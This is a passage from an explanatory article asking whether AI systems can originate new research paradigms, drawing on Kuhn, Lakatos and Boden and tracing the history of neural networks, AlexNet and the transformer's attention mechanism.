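# Whether AI can originate new research paradigms

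## What a new research paradigm is and how one could be recognised

A research paradigm is the body of exemplary achievements, concepts and standards from which a scientific community learns which problems count and what a solution looks like. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, gave the term this meaning in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where he argued that sciences sometimes replace one paradigm with another. Physics did so when it adopted relativity, and artificial intelligence arguably did so when most of its researchers turned to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. AI systems now solve hard research problems that people give them, but scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such systems could also originate a new paradigm.

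In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains a new concept. Mathematicians want to know why a statement is true as well as whether it is, so they build explanatory frameworks, which they call theory building. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* gives the example of negative numbers, since no calculator could take three from two until somebody had developed that concept. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who said in March that people prize problems like this one partly because they are "pretty sure" that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas.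 But a proof might instead combine a huge number of familiar techniques, so a solved conjecture is at best indirect evidence of a new paradigm. Saying what more a system would have to do requires an account of what changes when a field changes its paradigm.

### Kuhn's cycle, with relativity as the case

Kuhn divided the history of a mature science into long "normal" phases and occasional "revolutionary" ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lays out the sequence, and Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts the physics of light around 1900, which illustrates most of the steps.

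*Normal science* is research that solves problems inside an accepted paradigm. Kuhn compared it to solving a crossword, because the solver expects an answer to exist, knows the methods and succeeds or fails mostly by skill. Late nineteenth-century physicists described light with wave equations. Sound and water waves need a material to travel through, so physicists assumed light did too, and they called this material the ether.

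An *anomaly* is a result that the paradigm cannot explain despite repeated attempts. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two perpendicular paths. If the Earth moved through an ether, one beam should have come back slightly later than the other, but they detected no difference. The philosopher Karl Popper, whose views Kuhn opposed, held that one such reproducible result is enough to reject a theory. Kuhn observed that scientists usually ignore anomalies or explain them away. Hendrik Lorentz, for example, proposed that objects shorten in the direction they move through the ether, which would cancel the expected signal.

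A *crisis* begins when troublesome anomalies accumulate and a community loses confidence in its framework. The example fits this step loosely, because many physicists, including Michelson, still believed in the ether, and Lord Kelvin called it the one thing in physics whose existence was certain.

In a *revolution*, researchers revise the framework itself. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 assumes that the laws of physics are the same in every uniformly moving frame and that all observers in such frames measure the same speed of light in a vacuum. This makes the ether unnecessary, and space and time are no longer absolute. Kuhn held that no rule requires a community to make such a switch. Lorentz's theory and Einstein's at first explained the known data about equally well, and Einstein's gained its advantage later through consequences such as the equivalence of mass and energy.

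*New normal science* follows. Physicists worked out and tested the implications of relativity while taking its principles for granted. A field can also lose some explanations in a revolution, though Kuhn thought that a worthy new paradigm keeps most of the old one's power to solve problems.

On this account, a solution is normal science if the problem, the methods and the test of success all come from the existing paradigm. The fame or difficulty of the problem does not affect whether its solution is revolutionary.

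### What "paradigm" covers, and why paradigms are hard to compare

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" so loosely that readers complained, and in 1970 he added a postscript to separate its senses. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a concrete achievement that others copy, such as Newton's *Principia* or Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. An exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and sets the standard for judging proposed solutions. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a community shares, including theories, values, instruments, techniques and even metaphysics. Kuhn later called this the "disciplinary matrix". The distinction matters for AI because a single system could in principle produce an exemplar, but a disciplinary matrix exists only once a community has formed around one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kuhn was writing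 about physics, astronomy, chemistry, biology and geology. Applying his scheme to mathematics or AI research therefore stretches it.

Kuhn's most disputed claim is that successive paradigms are *incommensurable*, meaning they have no common measure. One reason is that words change their meaning. Mass is conserved in Newton's physics but convertible with energy in Einstein's. Standards change too. Many of Newton's contemporaries thought his theory of gravity a poor one because it gave no mechanism by which bodies act on each other at a distance. A century later physicists had stopped asking for a mechanism, and they thought better of Coulomb's law of electric attraction because its equation looked like Newton's. Kuhn still thought paradigms could be compared. He listed five values that all scientists share (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) and argued that scientists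 can agree on the list while interpreting and weighing its items differently.

If Kuhn is right, anyone who judges a new paradigm by the standards of the old one is likely to rate it poorly. Djajadikerta applies this point to automated "AI scientist" systems, whose designers have them rate their own hypotheses by simulated peer review or by agreement with established results. These tests would tend to reject proposals for new paradigms.

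### Lakatos, Laudan and the case for gradual change

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Kuhn had made scientific change look irrational. He analysed science in terms of research programmes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes as a "hard core" of central claims inside a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers adjust the belt and keep the core. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit shifted in a way that Newton's mechanics could not explain, but they kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one. Lakatos considered this reasonable. He called a programme progressive if its successive versions predict surprising new facts and some of those predictions come true. A programme degenerates if it only explains facts after others have found them. Scientists can then give a reason for switching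 programmes that does not depend on already accepting the new one.

The American philosopher Larry Laudan argued against the idea that a paradigm changes all at once, because if its theories, methods and aims all shifted together, nothing would stay fixed to justify the shift. He proposed that scientists usually replace these parts piecemeal, so that the parts that stay fixed can justify changes to the others. According to a notice that the University of California Press carries for his book, he widened "paradigm" into "research tradition" and measured progress by effectiveness in solving problems.

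Stephen Toulmin, another critic, held that revisions of basic ideas are frequent and mostly undramatic, and that they also happen within normal science. The discovery of the double helix does not fit Kuhn's account well. No crisis in biology preceded it, yet it transformed the subject because the structure immediately suggested how genetic information is copied. The critics' account leaves more room for AI than Kuhn's does, because if a good answer to an ordinary question can reorganise a field, a system that only answers questions might still start a revolution.

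Lakatos also wrote about mathematics, where Kuhn's anomalies have no obvious counterpart. His example is Euler's conjecture that any solid with flat faces satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V* is the number of corners, *E* the number of edges and *F* the number of faces. A cube satisfies it (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it does not (16 − 24 + 12 = 4). Mathematicians can respond by restricting the claim to "normal" solids or by looking for a deeper relation that covers every solid. Either way, the attempt at proof gives them a sharper concept of a polyhedron than the one they started with. Lakatos called such ideas proof-generated concepts. One place to look for theory building in a machine's proof is therefore among the definitions that a person or system had to invent to complete the argument.

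### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Kuhn and his critics describe what happens to communities, while Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, focused on ideas. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she defined creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, where "novel" may mean new to the person who has the idea or new in history. She distinguished three ways of generating such ideas.

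Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within the rules of an accepted style and finds out what they allow. Boden's examples in an essay for IAI include one more molecule in a known area of chemistry. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. August Kekulé broke the rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms when he proposed that benzene is a ring, and this opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

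Transformational creativity is the closest of these to a paradigm shift, but the match is imperfect. Boden conceded that no clear line separates it from exploration, since any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that the old rules forbade, so somebody has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. Computers can also change rules. Evolutionary programs have long made random changes to their own, but Boden thought the difficulty was recognising which of the results are worth having.

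She also thought, in 2009, that combination was the hardest of the three for a machine, because apt combinations draw on vast everyday and cultural knowledge that no program then had. Language models have removed a good part of that obstacle, because their training text covers much of what people have written down. Combination can be valuable in its own right, and the "new connection" between two areas that Tao hoped for would be an example.

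### When "it is only recombination" can be tested

Sceptics often argue that language models only recombine existing material. Jeannot (2026) writes in *The Industrialization of Research* that the models "recombine what they have been trained on", whereas special relativity required physicists to abandon the concepts available in 1905. According to an article at O'Reilly, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, similarly argues that models merely combine old ideas, phrases and words.

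Recombination can mean reusing words, phrases or ideas, and these are very different. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity consists almost entirely of German words and mathematical symbols that were already in use, so at that level relativity is a recombination, as is every other written theory. Ideas can also be reused in a new paradigm. Darwin took ideas from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics, and few people would deny that natural selection gave biology a new paradigm. If any reuse of old elements counts as recombination, no discovery could be a counterexample, so calling a theory a recombination does not help to determine whether it is a new paradigm.

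The claim becomes testable once someone specifies the elements, the permitted ways of combining them, and the date. For example, the elements could be the laws and assumptions that physicists accepted at the end of 1904. If a researcher may add assumptions and deduce consequences but never drop anything, relativity is out of reach, because it contradicts the accepted assumption of absolute time. If the researcher may also drop assumptions, relativity may be within reach, since two principles and a chain of deductions are enough to state it. Jeannot's contrast between abandoning and recombining is a contrast between these two sets of operations. It becomes a claim about AI only if someone adds that models cannot drop assumptions.

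The date matters because successful transformations become ordinary elements. A ring of carbon atoms broke the rules before Kekulé but is a standard component now, so a model that proposes one today may be repeating what was in its training data. Jeannot suggests giving an AI only the data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it arrives at relativity. This test fixes the date but leaves the other two choices open.

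Even when a result can be reached from a fixed set of ideas, it can be very hard to find. Boden remarked that a computer could produce novel combinations "until kingdom come". If a system picks the one worthwhile combination from an astronomical number, to say that it "only" recombined ideas leaves out most of what it did.

### How developers train language models

How far the charge of recombination applies to a language model depends partly on its training, which has two broad stages. In the first, developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text to predict each next word or fragment of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, so the model succeeds by matching what people wrote. In the second, developers use *verifiable rewards*, which come from automatic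 checks such as software tests or proof verification. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to accepted answers more probable. An early system of this type, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, learned by trial and error with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. With a companion geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal, according to ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems*. Djajadikerta's argument that prediction ties a system to the vocabulary of its data applies directly to the first stage but much less to the second, because a verifiable reward does not depend on resemblance to human text. Somebody still has to supply the problem and the check, however, and a proof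 checker cannot determine whether a new definition in a proof was worth making.

### Criteria for a paradigm-level contribution

*New concepts* are the quickest mark of a new paradigm to check. On the day a readable paper appears, specialists can list its definitions and search the earlier literature for them. They can make mistakes, because a new concept may go by an old word. Max Planck divided energy into "quanta" in 1900–01, and historians traditionally date the quantum concept from then, but Kuhn argued that Planck was using a calculating device and did not have a real physical discontinuity in mind until 1908, after Einstein had insisted on one. Finding out whether the result needs a definition also takes longer, because specialists have to try to get the result without it. For a proof that exists mainly as computer code, that could take months or years.

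Some of the *new problems opened* are visible at once, as with the double helix, but more often the evidence arrives slowly. Nobody could have used the data available in 1905 to decide between Einstein's theory and Lorentz's. Lakatos's demand for novel predictions helps, since anyone can record a prediction immediately, but testing it may take a long time. Copernicus's theory that the Earth circles the Sun, published in 1543, implied that the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, and astronomers did not detect this shift until 1838.

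Reviewers cannot tell at publication whether a contribution will lead a field to revise its standards, because those are the standards they would use to judge it. At most, they can flag as a candidate any work that does badly on the accepted measure but gives a reason to change that measure. The flag is weak, because most work that does badly is just bad. It is still worth having because a field can reject a correct claim, as when Ignaz Semmelweis's colleagues reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands.

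*Adoption by others* takes years almost by definition. It shows when researchers use the work as an exemplar, copying its method, teaching it to students and judging other solutions against it. Citations and press coverage are poor substitutes for this evidence. Adoption does not show that a theory is true, since astronomers had treated a Sun-centred system as established fact long before stellar parallax was first measured in 1838. But without adoption there is no paradigm in Kuhn's broad sense, and it is too early to look for it in results that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026.

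## How neural networks lost and regained their place in AI

AI has already gone through at least one change that resembles Kuhn's revolutions, recently enough for historians to interview the people involved. An artificial neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, which researchers call weights. Neural networks were a leading approach to machine intelligence around 1960, but most AI researchers had given them up by 1970. They returned in the 1980s, fell out of favour again in the 1990s, and displaced most of their rivals after 2012 under the name deep learning.

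### The perceptron and the 1969 book

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a model neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, added a rule for learning the weights from examples, and in the late 1950s developed the perceptron, a device for recognising images. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the only version he built in hardware, which had 400 photoelectric cells and used electric motors to adjust its weights as it learned.

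A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn every task. Suppose it has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, and fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *t*. With both weights at 1 and *t* at 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". To compute "exclusive or", it must fire when exactly one input is 1, which requires *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*, and therefore *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative and 2*t* is at least *t*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, and the perceptron wrongly fires when both inputs are 1. Adding an intermediate layer solves the problem. One unit in that layer computes "or", another computes "and", and the output unit fires when the "or" unit is on and the "and" unit is off. In the 1960s, however, nobody had an effective way to train intermediate layers.

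Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved a series of such limits in *Perceptrons* (1969). Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, found that the field was already in crisis by the mid-1960s, partly because Minsky had been making the same arguments since the late 1950s. In Olazaran's account the book, which is usually blamed for the field's collapse, only completed its decline. Rosenblatt had published a list of fifteen open problems in 1962, including how to train earlier layers. His machine also compared images by how much they overlapped, so after learning squares on the left of its field of view it could not recognise one on the right. Bernard Widrow's group, which had built its own networks, moved on to adaptive filters and antennas, and a third group, at the research institute SRI, turned to robotics.

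Funding also favoured *symbolic AI*, in which programmers write down facts and logical rules for a computer to manipulate. Cardon and colleagues report that from 1964 to 1974, a small circle of symbolic AI researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding from the US Air Force and ARPA, the defence research agency. In a later article, Olazaran argued that the official verdict against neural networks came out of symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy, since researchers in the area had interpreted the evidence in several ways. Papert later retold the standard history as a fairy tale, reproduced in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. In it, a jealous sister science sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her rival for defence money. Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct, but the important ones covered only simple perceptrons, and they were guessing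 that networks with more layers would also prove unproductive.

### The several inventors of backpropagation

The missing training method was *backpropagation*. After a network gives an answer, the method works out how much a small change in each weight would change the error. If a weight *w* affects an intermediate unit *h*, which affects the output *y*, the chain rule of calculus gives

d*E*/d*w* = d*E*/d*y* × d*y*/d*h* × d*h*/d*w*,

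where *E* is the error. A computer that works backwards from the output can reuse the factors it has already calculated, so the whole backward pass costs about as much as running the network once. Training then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The units' output has to change gradually with their input, which Rosenblatt's all-or-nothing units did not do.

Several people found the method, now called backpropagation. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, traces it in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) to work by Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961. The efficient general form apparently first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish mathematician, who did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos suggested using it to train neural networks in 1974 but did not publish the idea until 1981, probably because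 interest in AI had collapsed, according to *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018). David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular in 1986 by showing that a network's intermediate layers learn useful features by themselves.

The key algorithm was in print for sixteen years before it had much effect on AI. The 1986 demonstration came at a good time, because symbolic AI was about to run into trouble. Its main product in the 1980s was the expert system, which applied rules that programmers collected from specialists. MYCIN, for example, had 600 rules for diagnosing blood infections. Expert systems proved extremely complex and limited in performance, and the market for them collapsed, as did the market for the expensive workstations they ran on.

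### The years of support vector machines

Neural networks had some early commercial success. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten postcodes, and banks later used such networks to read the amounts on cheques. But a rival method from 1992, the support vector machine, did better on handwritten digits. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an interview in which Hinton recalled that machine learning researchers "really lost interest in backpropagation" because of this.

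A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training problem is *convex*, meaning the error is shaped like a single bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the best solution. A neural network's error has many valleys, and training may end in a poor one.

Many researchers considered this a disqualifying defect. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that nobody who worked on neural networks could publish a paper until 2010. Between 1995 and 2007, the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had little institutional support except from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. When the NIPS conference refused their papers in 2007, the group took participants to a Vancouver hotel for its own meeting. LeCun claimed that the field suffered from "convexitis". In his view,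 if a method works in experiments but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will, researchers are using the wrong theory.

### What AlexNet combined

The reversal came in a contest based on ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs that Li Fei-Fei's group presented in 2009. From 2010, its organisers challenged teams to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. A program could guess five categories for each picture and made an error if none was right. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network that researchers later named AlexNet. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) gives AlexNet's error rate as 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. The best result in the two previous years had been 25.8%.

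*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, reprinted from 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with 650,000 units and 60 million weights in eight layers, five of them convolutional. Most of AlexNet's ingredients were much older than the 2012 ImageNet contest.

| Ingredient | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Applies the same small detector at every position in an image | Kunihiko Fukushima, around 1980; LeCun combined it with backpropagation in 1989 |
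| Backpropagation | Calculates how each weight affects the error | Linnainmaa, 1970; popular from 1986 |
| Rectified units | Output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones unchanged, which speeds up training | Fukushima, 1969; Vinod Nair and Hinton revived them in 2010 |
| Dropout | Switches off random units during training, so that the network relies less on memorised examples | Hinton's group, 2012 |
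| Data augmentation | Adds altered copies of the training images | In use by the 1990s, for example on LeCun's handwritten digits |
| GPUs (graphics processors) | Perform many multiplications at once | Hardware for graphics and games; neural networks ran on them from 2004 |
| ImageNet | Supplies 1.2 million labelled training images | Li's group, 2009 |

Convolution addresses a problem that Rosenblatt's machine could not solve. It applies the same detector across the whole image, so it can find a square wherever the square appears. Dropout is the only ingredient that dates from the year of the contest. The central combination of deep convolutional networks and GPUs also had a precedent. Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland had used it and won four computer vision contests between May 2011 and September 2012, according to Dotan and Milli.

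Researchers still had to make the combination work at a much larger size. Krizhevsky's code split the network between two GPUs because one had too little memory. Researchers mostly find the number and size of the layers by trial and error, a task that one of Cardon's interviewees, a French pioneer of deep learning, compared to linking 100 elements with ten possible choices for each. Taken literally, that gives 10¹⁰⁰ designs. The search cannot have been quite that hard, because networks with different designs won the contest in the years that followed, but finding a good design is an achievement even if no part is new. AlexNet was combination and exploration in Boden's terms, yet it changed how a whole field worked.

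### Insight, persistence or hardware

Some accounts credit the return of neural networks to a new insight, that networks need depth and should learn their own features. Computer vision researchers had spent years designing edge and corner detectors by hand, and AlexNet did better with features it learned from the pixels. Bengio and LeCun had already argued in 2007 that shallow methods, including support vector machines, could not handle large and varied data.

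But learned features were the main point of the 1986 paper, and LeCun's postcode reader used them on images three years later. One witness told Cardon and colleagues that, at the meeting where Krizhevsky presented AlexNet, Li asked LeCun whether these networks differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun answered that they were "exactly the same". His answer was partly a boast, and it leaves out rectified units and dropout, but it fits the dates in the table. AlexNet did not use the most prominent new idea of the 2000s, Hinton's method of training a network one layer at a time before training it as a whole.

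Cardon and colleagues put more weight on the persistence of the minority. When large datasets arrived, somebody had to know how to train deep networks, and the vision researcher they interviewed thought only five laboratories in the world did. But persistence alone had not been enough, since the same researcher remembered LeCun promoting a ten-layer network that worked no better than his previous one. These recollections also date from after neural networks had succeeded. Kuhn noted that scientists rewrite their textbooks after a revolution so that the past seems to lead directly to the present, and Olazaran describes similar rewriting when neural networks revived in the 1980s. People who stuck for decades with an approach that never worked are less likely to give interviews about it, so it is hard to know how often such persistence succeeds.

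In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributes the delay largely to computers. By her definition, an idea wins the lottery if it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. An ordinary processor, or CPU, handles instructions one after another and exchanges data with memory through a single channel. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which overwhelms that channel. GPUs do many such multiplications in parallel. Hooker compares a 2012 Google system that learned to recognise cats on 16,000 CPU cores with one that did the same task a year later on two CPU cores and four GPUs.

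Specialised machines could have helped earlier, but most of those companies and laboratories built in the 1980s favoured logic programs, and chips for neural networks had too few customers to stay on the market. LISP and Prolog, the usual AI programming languages, also suited logical rules and made networks cumbersome to write. In a comment on *the perceptron controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a computer engineer adds that early computers saved money by reusing one small arithmetic circuit for everything, while a parallel network would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon.

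Hooker admits that it is hard to establish what would have happened with different hardware, but her account still best explains the timing. LeCun's early postcode work used 9,298 images, and AlexNet applied much the same principles to more than a hundred times as many. Krizhevsky's team wrote that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

Building the ImageNet database took thousands of paid workers to label the pictures, and an unpopular judgement about what the field needed. Jia Deng, who led the ImageNet paper, recalled sceptics asking why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognise one well. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) cites Kuhn's point that the reigning paradigm shapes the development of new tools, but GPUs owed almost nothing to AI research, and mainly people who played video games paid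 for their development.

Hardware now favours established kinds of neural network. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to correct weaknesses of convolution, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about hardware that manufacturers optimise for transformers, the design behind current language models. An idea that seems to fail today may therefore be failing only because current chips run it poorly.

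### How well Kuhn's account fits

Dotan and Milli compare Kuhn's paradigms with what they call model-types, such as neural networks or support vector machines. Researchers commit to a model-type because of an exemplary success, and the commitment then guides which problems they choose and which solutions they consider. AlexNet was an exemplar of this kind for neural networks. However, a model-type is not a theory of the world, so it has no direct equivalent of a failed prediction.

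There is little sign of a crisis in Kuhn's sense just before 2012. Symbolic AI had suffered one around 1990, but computer vision researchers in 2012 were enthusiastic about ImageNet and making slow progress with their own methods. One of Cardon's interviewees remembered the leading conventional entries as less than a percentage point apart. The small gap may mean that these methods were near their limit, but nobody seems to have treated it as an anomaly until AlexNet showed how much improvement was possible.

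The change was also less sudden than the story of the contest suggests. Cardon and colleagues searched a database of scientific publications for terms from each tradition and found that work on neural networks already dominated citations by the mid-1990s, when its leading proponents were entering their worst years in machine learning. Their search also counted papers by engineers and scientists who only used networks as a tool. Even so, different communities clearly changed their minds at different times, as one would expect from Laudan's piecemeal account.

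By 2014 nearly all entries to the ImageNet challenge used deep learning, but a single contest should not have settled the matter if the camps were incommensurable. Dotan and Milli reply that the choice of contest was itself in dispute. Support vector machines often do better with little data and neural networks with a lot, so the choice of dataset size largely determines which method wins. Results on handwritten digits had counted against neural networks in the 1990s, and Schmidhuber's four victories in other contests had made much less impression than AlexNet's. ImageNet could settle the question in computer vision because researchers there had accepted it as a fair test two years before a neural network won it. Researchers argued about standards mostly when Li's group proposed such a large dataset and during the dispute over convexity.

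This supports a weak form of Kuhn's claim. The two sides understood each other's words and could read the same error rates, but they disagreed about what a good method should offer. Some people at Krizhevsky's talk wanted to know why his network worked, and he could not tell them. By adopting deep learning, the field gained accuracy but gave up guarantees and explanations it had valued, and error rates cannot show whether that exchange is worth making. The field also came to treat large amounts of data and computing as normal, which, Dotan and Milli argue, favours rich companies and harms privacy and the environment.

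Lakatos's idea of research programmes fits the years when neural networks were out of favour better than Kuhn's idea of paradigms does. Proponents of neural networks held on to what Lakatos called a hard core, in this case the belief that layered networks can learn what they need from examples, and blamed failures on small datasets, slow computers or poor settings. They turned out to be right. But supporters of a hopeless programme can make the same excuses for just as long, and in 2005 the results did not show whether this programme was hopeless.

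### What an automated researcher of 2005 would have needed

Missing techniques would not have been the main obstacle for an AI system looking for better ways to recognise images in 2005. It could have found backpropagation, convolution, data augmentation and rectified units in the literature, along with a first report of a neural network running on a GPU. It would have had to invent dropout or do without it, as Schmidhuber's team did when it won its contests.

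Computing power was a larger obstacle. AlexNet took about six days to train on two GPUs in 2012. If chips doubled in power every two years, those of 2005 were about eleven times slower, and the same run would have taken roughly two months. The older chips also had far less memory and were awkward to program for anything but graphics, so training would have been very difficult but perhaps not impossible. Data was even scarcer. As late as 2010, the established image contest, PASCAL VOC, had only 19,737 pictures in 20 categories. An AI system could not have produced a million labelled photographs by reasoning, so it would have had to persuade somebody to pay for them.

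An AI system's willingness to pursue an unpopular approach would have mattered mainly at that point. On the small benchmarks of the day, support vector machines would have scored better on the automatic checks that now guide many AI systems. A simulated peer reviewer who shared the views of real reviewers would also have preferred them. The system would have needed a reason to expect the ranking to change with scale. It could have looked for one with little computation by training both methods on 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 examples and comparing how fast each improved. It is uncertain whether the datasets of 2005 would have shown the difference, since neural networks did well on a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits without winning over the supporters of other methods.

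## Where the transformer came from

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, for translation. Like AlexNet, the transformer consisted mostly of parts that other researchers had already published. It also left out recurrence, which most leading translation systems relied on, so whether it counts as a recombination depends partly on how one treats that omission.

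### How attention works

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each by a vector, a list of numbers. A token's meaning often depends on other tokens. In "the dog barked because it was hungry", for example, "it" refers to the dog. Attention gives each token a new vector that draws on the other tokens' vectors.

The network first multiplies each token's vector by three tables of learned weights, which produces a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A high score marks a token as relevant. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the resulting weights are positive and sum to 1. The output is the average of the values with these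 weights. For all tokens at once, the formula is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*,

where the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the tokens' queries, keys and values, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and *d* is the number of entries in a key.

Suppose there are only three tokens, *d* is 4, and the query for "it" is (2, 2, 0, 0).

| Token | Key | Value | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight |
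|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| barked | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| it | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The new vector for "it" is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (0, 0) = (0.67, 0.24), which comes mostly from "dog".

Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing with *d*, the number of entries in each query and key. If those entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance *d*. Without the division, scores of 8 would be common when *d* is 64, and a token with a score of 8 would get about 3,000 times the weight of a token with a score of 0. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training then stalls, because small changes in the scores hardly affect the output.

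### What earlier researchers contributed

The oldest relevant idea is fast weights. In an ordinary network the weights stay fixed after training, but Christoph von der Malsburg suggested in 1981 that some connections might change quickly in response to the input. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) used backpropagation to train a "slow" network to read each input and compute changes to the weights of a "fast" network. The fast network then served as a short-term memory. In one experiment the system learned to store which of three parking slots held a car.

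Large networks have far too many weights for the slow network to have a separate output for every fast weight. Schmidhuber's alternative needs only one output *a* for each unit where connections start and one output *b* for each unit where they end, and it changes the weight between two units by *a* × *b*. On a simple memory task, the system took 800 time steps to learn with this rule and 300 with separate outputs.

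The modern use of attention grew out of work on recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a vector that summarises what came before. In 2013 Alex Graves trained one to produce handwriting from typed text. It learned to place a soft window, which could only move forward, over the typed characters, so that each pen stroke depended mostly on the letter it was drawing.

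The one-way restriction does not suit translation, because languages order their words differently. Translation networks at the time also compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-size vector. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had the network compute, for each word it produced, a weighted average over all positions in the source sentence. A course notebook from Northeastern University credits them with removing the restriction. They scored relevance with a small neural network instead of a dot product. According to Turing Post, Bengio came up with the name "attention".

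Other groups used attention to read from a memory. Graves and colleagues' 2014 Neural Turing Machine had a controller network that read and wrote a table of numbers through several parallel "heads" (Fleuret, *Attention for Memory and Sequence Translation*). In 2015, end-to-end memory networks stored each sentence in two forms, one for matching against a question and one for producing the answer, which is roughly the transformer's division between keys and values.

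In 2016 Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata put attention inside a recurrent network so that, when processing each word, it could directly use earlier words in the same sentence, a technique researchers call self-attention. That year Ankur Parikh and colleagues published the decomposable attention model, which has no recurrence and predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of Parikh's co-authors, then proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention in translation, and co-wrote the 2017 paper with seven others.

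The transformer also depends on two methods for training deep networks. Backpropagation multiplies the training signal by one factor per layer, and if each factor is 0.5, the signal shrinks to about a millionth after 20 layers. A *residual connection* adds a layer's input to its output, giving *x* + *f*(*x*) instead of *f*(*x*). The factor becomes 1 + *f*′(*x*), which stays near 1 when *f*′(*x*) is small. In *Five Months in Munich*, the blogger akmaier traces this idea from a 1991 thesis by Sepp Hochreiter, Schmidhuber's student, to the highway networks of May 2015 and the better-known ResNet of that December. *Layer normalisation*, which Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Hinton published in 2016, rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard mean and spread.

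### What the 2017 paper added

A recurrent network has to process the first word of a sentence before the second, so a GPU cannot work on all the words at once. Two convolutional translation systems, ByteNet and ConvS2S, had already avoided this, but they need more steps to connect words that are farther apart. Self-attention connects any two words in one step, though its computation grows with the square of the sentence's length.

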